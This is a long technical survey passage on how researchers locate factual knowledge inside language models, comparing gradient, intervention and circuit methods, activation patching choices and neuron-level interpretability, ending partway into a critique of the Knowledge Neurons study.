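# Locating Knowledge in Language Models: Gradient, Intervention and Circuit Methods Compared

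## What it means to locate knowledge in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training on large amounts of text leaves the network with a good deal of factual knowledge, stored in its millions or billions of weights. Some of that knowledge goes out of date, some is private, and some could help a person carry out an attack. People who want to correct or remove a single item without retraining the whole network therefore have a reason to ask where it is stored. Localization is the attempt to identify a limited set of model parts that hold or carry a given piece of knowledge.

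Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and write every such fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city in which something stands) and an object (Seattle). In most of the literature, to say that a model "knows" the fact means only that it ranks the object first when a prompt gives the subject and the relation, preferably in any wording.

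Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. It is far smaller than current systems, but it runs on almost any hardware, and researchers still use it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) uses it to demonstrate a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts.

### From the prompt to "Seattle"

Nearly all current language models, including GPT models, are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a collection of parts that all add to one shared vector. Localization research depends heavily on this view.

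The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (GPT-2 cuts "Needle" into "Need" and "le"), and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer then adds two things to the stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, the rule is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

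where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the layer's attention block, and MLP is its feed-forward block (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron").

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", several tokens after the subject ends, so whatever it retrieves about the Space Needle while processing the name has to reach "of" through a head. The MLPs work on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual division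 of labour, in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, and MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "of" by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the score for "Seattle" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP at the last position and one for the original embedding. We can therefore ask how much each part contributed, but the terms include only direct contributions. An MLP that acts at the token "le" has no term in the sum. It affects the score only through heads that later read from that position, so a method that counted only direct contributions would miss its influence.

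### The MLP as keys and values

Most claims about where facts sit concern the MLPs. An MLP multiplies the stream vector $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. Neuron by neuron, the computation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, v_u, \qquad n_u(x) = g(k_u \cdot x)$$

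where $k_u$ is the neuron's slice of the first matrix and $v_u$ its slice of the second. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost exactly the formula of a neural memory, an older design that compares an input with a set of keys and returns a mixture of the matching values. The only difference is that a neural memory normalizes the mixing coefficients. The paper went on to conjecture what the entries contain: each key detects some pattern in the input, and its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. On this reading, some neuron might have a key that matches the stream after "Space Needle" and a value that pushes up "Seattle".

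Meng and colleagues read the same formula differently. They treat the whole vector of neuron activations as the key, and the second matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory, meaning a single matrix that satisfies $WK \approx V$ for a large collection of keys $K$ and values $V$. (Neither kind of key is related to the keys in attention heads.) Benz and colleagues call the two readings the per-neuron and per-layer views, and note that the per-layer view allows infinitely many keys. A researcher who takes the per-neuron view has reason to look for a handful of neurons, while one who takes the per-layer view looks for a layer and a token position, and has no particular reason to expect any single neuron to matter much.

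Single neurons are also imperfect units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues connect this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. One response is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to re-express activations as combinations of a few directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers dispute how much this improves on plain neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the gain in interpretability is small.

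Newer architectures add more parts in which to look for knowledge. Llama 3 has gated MLPs, in which an additional matrix helps set each neuron's activation. DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into many "experts", only a few of which process any given token, so researchers can also try to find the relevant expert. The word "component" covers any part that a method can score, including a layer, head, MLP, expert, neuron, weight matrix or single weight.

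### Three questions to ask of a component

Appendix F of *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) compares localization methods and sorts them into three families: gradient, intervention and circuit. Four of the same authors had used a rougher version of this classification in *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which grouped earlier work under gradients, weight attribution and the estimation of causal effects.

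Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a component. For one neuron on the Space Needle prompt, the derivative shows how much the probability of "Seattle" would change if the neuron's activation rose by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this derivative for every neuron at once. But the derivative is only reliable for small changes. A neuron can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero if the output has levelled off around the neuron's current value. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the known faults of plain gradients. It is one reason for using integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a baseline value to the actual one.

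Intervention methods test how the output changes when a component takes a different value. A researcher can set the neuron to zero, or replace its activation with one from a prompt about another landmark, and then check whether the model still answers "Seattle". This measures the actual change in output, whereas a gradient extrapolates from a slope. The result depends on the replacement value and on whether the test removes or restores the component. If removing a component destroys the answer, the model needed that component. If restoring it in a damaged run brings the answer back, the component was sufficient under those conditions. The two tests can disagree when two components back each other up, because restoring either one may recover the answer while removing either one has no effect.

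Circuit methods look for a subgraph of the model, made up of certain heads, certain MLPs and the connections between them, that is sufficient to produce the answer. A good circuit does this with few connections. For the Space Needle, the subgraph might contain an MLP that retrieves the city at the token "le" and a head that carries it to the token "of". Researchers test the subgraph by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still answers "Seattle".

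The families overlap, as the paper's own classification shows. Its table lists Knowledge Neurons, an early method for tying facts to individual MLP neurons, under intervention, although the accompanying description says the method scores neurons with integrated gradients. The text includes CLUE among the intervention methods, while the table puts it under circuit. One of the two versions of CLUE in the table finds its circuit by edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection.

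The three names are confusing partly because "gradient" and "intervention" are ways of measuring, whereas "circuit" is a type of result that either measurement can be used to find. People also mix up the search with what a researcher does afterwards. Knowledge Neurons finds its neurons with gradients and then suppresses or amplifies them; only the second step is an intervention. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats locating and steering as separate stages, a distinction that also clarifies the methods in the table. Among the others listed there, DEPN looks for neurons that leak private data, MEMIT rewrites many facts at once, and WAGLE and CLUE are used for unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge.

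| Method | Family in *Navigating by Old Maps* | How it finds the components | How it then changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | Gradient | Gradients accumulated as a neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value | Fine-tuning (further training) |
| WAGLE | Gradient | A score for each weight, from gradients on the data to forget and the data to retain | Fine-tuning |
| Knowledge Neurons | Intervention | Integrated gradients | Suppressing or amplifying the neurons |
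| MEMIT | Intervention | Causal tracing, which restores single activations in a damaged run | A closed-form edit: new weights from a formula |
| CLUE with Edge Pruning | Circuit (text: intervention) | Circuit search | Fine-tuning |
| CLUE with EAP | Circuit | Circuit search with gradient estimates | Fine-tuning |

If we classify methods by how they find components, Knowledge Neurons is a gradient method and CLUE is a circuit method, even though CLUE ends in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues use six families instead of three, adding probing (training a small classifier on activations), activation size, and vocabulary projection (passing an internal vector through the unembedding matrix to see which tokens score highest).

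### What "the fact is stored here" can mean

If one of these methods points to layer 18, someone might conclude that the location of the Space Needle "is stored" there. That conclusion can mean three different things.

Locating a fact in a component of a language model, such as layer 18, can mean that an observer can read the fact out there, for example by using a probe or a vocabulary projection to recover "Seattle" from the layer's activations. It can also mean that the model uses the component, so that disturbing it disturbs the answer. Or it can mean that changing the component's weights changes the knowledge, ideally in every wording and without damaging other facts. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, and for each pair, there are examples or clear reasons for treating the two claims separately.

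The first two can point to different layers, as they do for the Space Needle. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and used causal tracing to identify layer 18 as decisive for the answer "Seattle". Yet vocabulary projection already ranked "Seattle" among the ten most likely tokens at layer 3. The reverse can also happen in principle, since a model may use information in a form that a particular probe can't decode.

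The part of a model that uses a fact is also not necessarily the best place to edit it. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit, and that editing weights outside the location it identifies can change the fact. The additive stream helps explain this, since a later layer can add a vector that cancels "Seattle" and promotes "Paris" while the part that produced "Seattle" works as before.

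A successful edit is not enough to show where knowledge is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) describes a case where the evidence from editing looked strong, then shows that optimal edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does mean that we can't infer the knowledge was at the edited location unless the same edit has also been tried elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) challenges a similar assumption about unlearning, that confining an update to certain parameters is in itself a sign of effective removal.

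### Precision, stability and cost

Whichever claim a researcher has in mind, three properties decide how useful the answer is.

A method is precise if the components it names are the right ones and there are few of them. A method that named the whole model would never miss anything, but it would be useless. Which components are right also depends on the claim, since the best place to edit a fact may not be a good place to read it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) judges that both integrated gradients and causal tracing often have low precision, and adds that the circuits behind a piece of knowledge typically extend over many layers. If so, some of the imprecision may come from how the model stores knowledge rather than from the methods. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about Knowledge Neurons in *Knowledge Localization*.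 They argue that the method's assumption that a fact sits in a few neurons may be too rigid. If it is, the method finds a short list of neurons partly because it assumes there is one.

A method is stable if its answer holds across new samples, different settings of the method, and further training of the model. When Benz and colleagues reworded the Space Needle prompt to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the layer identified by causal tracing moved from 18 to 14. For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings led to layers 16, 12 and 20. These few hand-picked prompts on one old model show that the problem exists but give little evidence of how common it is. The results are compatible with the report by Meng and colleagues that causal tracing is robust to different ways of adding the noise that damages the run. Since a method can be stable under only some kinds of variation, researchers who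 claim stability need to specify which kind they mean.

*Navigating by Old Maps* turns stability across samples into a number. The procedure draws two random subsets $s$ and $s'$, each a fifth of the task's data, and extracts a circuit from each. It then ranks all connections by the size of their effect, and computes Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings:

$$CS = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(C_s, C_{s'})\right]$$

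A value of 1 means the connections rank in the same order in both samples. The same paper tracks how far circuits move during fine-tuning, which is the third kind of stability. A high score doesn't make a location correct. A method that returned layer 17 for every fact would be perfectly stable, but its answer would give no information about where the model stores facts about the Space Needle.

A method's computational demand is the number of passes through the model it needs to produce an answer, and the memory those passes use. For the Space Needle prompt, one backward pass yields the gradient for every neuron at every position. Testing the residual stream by intervention takes a separate run for each combination of token and layer, which is 432 runs for nine tokens and 48 layers. Circuit search examines the connections between components, which far outnumber the components themselves,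 and Chen and colleagues concede in *Navigating by Old Maps* that it is very hard to scale to the largest models. Computational demand also limits how well anyone can check the other two properties, since repeating the intervention test for ten wordings of the same fact takes 4,320 runs.

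## Setting up the question: prompts, contrasts, scores and units

A researcher who wants to find where a model stores the Space Needle's location must first choose which prompts to use, what to compare them with, how to score the output, and what kind of component to examine. Any of these choices can change the answer.

### Prompts

A component that matters for "The Space Needle is in the city of" may be responding to the phrasing rather than the fact. Benz and colleagues found that rewording alone can move the decisive layer. A component that stays important across ten paraphrases is more likely to be responding to the fact. But paraphrases keep both the subject and the relation fixed, so they can't distinguish a component that handles the Space Needle in general from one that handles its city.

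In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) keep the subject fixed and vary the relation, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They contrast this with the Knowledge Neurons method, which used paraphrases of a single fact. Their prompts pick out neurons for a person, whereas paraphrases are meant to find neurons for one fact about that person. Someone who wants to change only the Space Needle's city needs paraphrases of that fact, plus some prompts about the tower's height or age to check that the component they find isn't equally active on those.

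In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend exploring with narrow variations in the prompt, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a finding, they recommend a wide range of prompts. Either way, the result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

It also makes sense to keep only facts that the model gets right. If GPT-2 XL hasn't learned where a building stands, no experiment can show which part of the model holds the answer. This filter removes a lot of data. Zhang and Nanda (2023) built 145 pairs of factual prompts for *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and GPT-2 XL was right only 49% of the time. In one experiment, Yona and colleagues kept 109 of 262 questions, even though they counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. The remaining facts tend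 to be well known, so a location found this way may not hold for obscure ones.

### The contrast

An activation's importance is always relative to some other value it could have had. Plain gradients compare it with infinitesimally close values, but every other method needs an explicit alternative value.

The simplest alternative is to set the activation to zero, which requires no second prompt. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zeroing an MLP also removes whatever it does for grammar or for recognizing that the text is in English, and the answer may get worse for those reasons. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is slightly better justified because it keeps the component's typical output.

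Causal tracing produces a damaged run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to write a second prompt. The noise has to be strong enough. Heimersheim and Nanda report that at a level just below the one originally used, the model can still recover the right completion, which qualifies the claim by Meng and colleagues that the method is robust to how the noise is added.

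A matched prompt replaces the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens. This lets the researcher choose which information to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with a prompt about the Louvre shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, and comparing it with an Italian version shows which handle language. If both prompts are about the Colosseum but the correct completion is the city for one and the country for the other, the comparison shows which parts select the attribute.

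The same control hides some relevant components. If one prompt is about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about which country Joe Biden leads, the comparison misses every component that prepares the model to name a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs. Some subjects also have no counterpart of the right length.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice between noise and a matched subject matters. They ran the factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, damaged the subject in one of these two ways, and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with matched subjects. Across window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with matched subjects.

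Their explanation is that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. The evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In undamaged runs, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%, while after a matched swap they still worked normally, with the roles reversed. Restoring the heads that guide them fully recovered the answer after a swap, but only about half recovered it after noise.

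This makes matched prompts the better default, but as Zhang and Nanda say, it doesn't mean the layer-16 peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper peak. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was the largest model they tested. Later researchers have largely followed their advice. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues use matched prompts by default on two newer models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. This supports the advice less strongly than repeating the comparison on those models would.

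Even with a matched prompt, the results depend on which words change. On the sentence with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three copying heads when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

### The output score

To say how much a change matters, a researcher has to reduce the model's output to a number. The probability of "Seattle" is the obvious candidate. Another is the logit difference, where logits are the raw token scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If the matched prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, this is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". Writing $LD$ for that difference, researchers usually scale the effect of restoring a component as

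$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For a fact the model doesn't know, the denominator can be close to zero and the ratio meaningless, which is another reason to filter the prompts.

Probability can miss components that push against the right answer, because a probability already near zero can barely fall further. In the experiment with names, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no component could score below −0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. A head known to work against the right name scored −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference did detect it.

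The logit difference also doesn't change when a head raises the scores of all cities equally, because the increase cancels out. Measured by probability, that head may appear to carry information about Seattle. However, using the logit difference requires the researcher to name a specific wrong answer, and noise doesn't supply one.

The choice of score can change where factual knowledge seems to be. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLPs at that token and compared the sum with that for the subject's middle tokens. With matched prompts, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Editing a model at the last subject token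 therefore relies on a result that depends partly on the score.

A third option, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the clean run's. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and it detects side effects that comparing the scores of two cities would miss. But it also counts shifts among words unrelated to the question. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits but recommend the logit difference for localization. Their recommendation still seems right for a single fact with a natural wrong answer.

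### Noising and denoising

Given a clean and a corrupted prompt, researchers can copy activations from either run into the other. In noising, the removal test, the model runs on the clean prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. In denoising, the restoration test, the model runs on the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its clean value.

Whether the two agree depends on how the components combine. Suppose one component, the receiver, adds 4 logits in favour of "Seattle" when fully active and gets its input from two others, the senders. In an OR gate, one clean sender is enough to activate the receiver fully. In an AND gate, both senders must be clean, and in an ADDER gate, each sender contributes half.

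| Gate | Noising one sender | Noising both | Denoising one sender | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 logits lost | 4 lost | 4 restored | 4 restored |
| AND | 4 lost | 4 lost | 0 restored | 4 restored |
| ADDER | 2 lost | 4 lost | 2 restored | 4 restored |

Noising one component at a time makes it look as if neither sender in an OR gate matters, because the other sender is enough to activate the gate. Denoising one at a time leads to the same mistake with an AND gate, because the other sender is still corrupted. Noising and denoising give the same figure only for the ADDER gate.

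Real models contain rough versions of these gates. Some attention heads become active as backups when another head fails, which resembles OR. The backup is usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it compensated for about 70% of the drop. At that rate, noising the main head in the example would lower the score by about 1.2 logits instead of leaving it unchanged. AND-like structures arise when a later component needs both an earlier component's output and something else.

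Denoising also tends to hide what happens earlier in the model. If a head carries "Seattle" forward from an earlier MLP, putting only the head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, because that output already contains what the MLP retrieved. The test shows that the head's output is sufficient, but not that the head could have produced it without the MLP.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the search in both directions and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The comparison works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If noising returns many more, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND.

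They tested the proposal on GPT-2 small, using three search methods on the name-completion task, a task about years, and grammatical agreement. Removing a circuit found in both directions hurt performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less of the mechanism. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. Under noising alone, some search methods keep one sender of an OR gate more or less by chance, so the sender they keep differs between runs.

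When run in isolation, however, the combined circuits matched the full model's output no better than the ordinary ones, because an OR gate works with only one of its senders and noising had already found one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their method is better than existing ones. The missing sender still matters for removing a fact, because it could keep supplying the fact after an edit to the other sender. None of the three tasks involved recalling facts, so the size of this benefit for knowledge removal is unknown.

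### Which parts to score

Testing large units takes little compute and gives strong effects. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream at each layer and token, then moving to individual MLPs and heads, and only then to anything smaller. But large units locate knowledge less precisely, and it is easy to report the result as more precise than it is. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time and found only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers were partly working together, so a result from a five-layer window should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its middle layer.

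The choice of unit should also depend on what the researcher plans to do next. An activation exists only while the model processes one prompt, whereas an edit changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues study how fine-tuning changes a model, so they treat each weight matrix as a component, such as the query matrix in attention or the second matrix of an MLP. Some unlearning methods target single weights, which allows very selective changes but reveals little about what any one weight does.

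Learned sparse features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, are supposed to be easier to interpret. Anthropic (2025) described an approach that identifies such features and then traces how they interact. But researchers who use this approach study an approximation of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Features are also hard to trace through an MLP because each one typically combines a very large number of neurons (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

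### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Neurons avoid both problems, since they are part of the model and need no extra training. Researchers turned away from them because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and the standard explanation was superposition. Zhang and colleagues still present that view in the April 2026 version of their survey, but several studies from the same year challenge it.

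In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models for the difference.

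Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing is ordinary growth. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. That is plausible, but it also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the figure also changes with the threshold for weak activations. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

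Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

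*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's. A neuron could add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others without ever adding both at once.

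Their result on facts matters more for localization. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally stood for concepts related to that fact. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a fact may not be stored in just a few of them.

The claim about sparsity also looks weaker in absolute numbers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That leaves many candidates in a search for the neurons behind one fact. The study doesn't test whether the neurons have clear meanings, so it doesn't challenge Cammarata's 90% figure.

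### Neurons for single people and places

The best case for a short list comes from Yona and colleagues, who looked for neurons tied to one person, place or organization and called them entity cells. They took 200 popular entities and ran several prompts about each. For every MLP neuron they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and expressed it as $z$, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

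$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

with both quantities taken across the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and about equally to all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

A high score shows only a correlation, so they intervened as well. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut a normalized measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a test of this kind. Flipping an activation's sign is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero, so these results don't show the effect of removing the neuron.

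The reverse test replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". The researchers set the stream at "X" to an average over entities and then activated the entity's neurons. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated neurons for a different entity or none. Activating several neurons worked little better than activating one, succeeding for 42 of 79 entities rather than 41. The conditions were favourable, since the test included only neurons that had passed the suppression test and questions the model could already answer, and the researchers tuned the activation strength for each entity. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they examined.

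Obama's neuron also responds to misspellings of his name, and suppressing it impairs recall about him in general, so an entity cell isn't the location of a fact, even where the effect is strong. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over many neurons, because the model could use one early neuron to recognize a person and still need many later ones to retrieve each attribute. Correcting only the name of a person's spouse would mean looking among those later neurons.

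## Scoring neurons and weights with gradients

Ranking a large number of neurons or weights takes the least compute with gradients, but gradients only reliably predict the effects of small changes. Researchers usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as switching a neuron off.

### From a slope to an integral

Let $F(a)$ be the model's output, for example the probability of "Seattle", as a function of one neuron's activation $a$. To estimate how much of the output depends on the activation being $a$ instead of some baseline value $a_0$, the simplest approach multiplies the gradient by the change:

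$$F(a) - F(a_0) \approx (a - a_0)\,F'(a)$$

This first-order estimate can be badly wrong unless $F$ is a straight line, in which case it is exact. Suppose $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises until $a = 1$ and then stays flat. At $a = 2$ the output is 1, and switching the neuron off would reduce it to 0. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the neuron's score is zero even though it is responsible for the entire output.

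Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = (a - a_0)\int_0^1 F'\big(a_0 + \alpha(a - a_0)\big)\,d\alpha = F(a) - F(a_0)$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, which is the true difference. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

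$$\mathrm{IG}(a) \approx \frac{a - a_0}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} F'\Big(a_0 + \tfrac{k}{m}(a - a_0)\Big)$$

With 20 points, nine lie on the rising part of the curve and one falls exactly on the bend, so the sum is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which slope the software uses at the bend.

If only one neuron moves along the path, its integrated gradient equals the change in output from setting that neuron to its baseline. A researcher could measure that change without gradients, by running the model one extra time. Gradients save work when many neurons move together, because each backward pass gives the slopes for all of them. The scores still add up to the total change in output, but each neuron's share depends on how the other neurons change along the path. The score also depends on the baseline, and the usual choice of zero is as arbitrary here as in an intervention.

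### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind individual facts. They studied BERT-base, a model trained to fill in blanks, with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored the neurons at the position of the blank. The output $F$ was the probability of "Dublin", the baseline was zero, and the sum had 20 steps.

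They then narrowed the list in two stages. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose scores were more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for more than a certain share of the different wordings of the same fact, to remove those that respond to the phrasing rather than the fact. They started this share at 70% and adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

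The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts and 34 relations. The researchers adjusted the cutoff to produce a number in that range, so the figure is not evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but ranked neurons by how strongly they were active. Two facts with different relations then shared 1.92 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 under the gradient scores. Two facts with the same relation still shared 1.23 neurons under the gradient scores, so some of these neurons seem to belong to the relation (such as being a capital) rather than to one fact.

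The interventions give stronger evidence. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing and doubling the neurons picked by activation size lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%. These tests added information because the gradient scores may not have measured each neuron's individual effect. An integrated gradient that varies only one neuron equals the effect of zeroing that neuron. But for a fact with nine prompts, a separate 20-step path for each of BERT's 36,864 neurons would require more than six million gradient evaluations, and the search took only 13.3 seconds. The computation therefore presumably changed many neurons' activations at once, which could have made the individual scores misleading.

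A relative drop of 29% is also modest. It would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the correct answer would often still rank first.

Dai and colleagues also collected sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 for texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 for texts that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to one calling it an iconic destination in Ireland, so these neurons responded to something more specific than the two names appearing together.

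Finally, the researchers tried to change facts. For each neuron on the list, they took its value vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream, then subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became its top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never made the new answer the top prediction. To erase a whole relation, they set the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on the others. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. The neurons are clearly involved with the facts, but the edit failed about two times in three, so it is weak evidence that the facts are stored only in those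 neurons.

### The same search finds grammar

Dai and colleagues' results gave rise to what its critics call the knowledge neuron thesis, which holds that a language model recalls facts through MLP weights that work like a key-value memory, and that changing those weights changes the facts it recalls. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by running the same search on something that isn't a fact.

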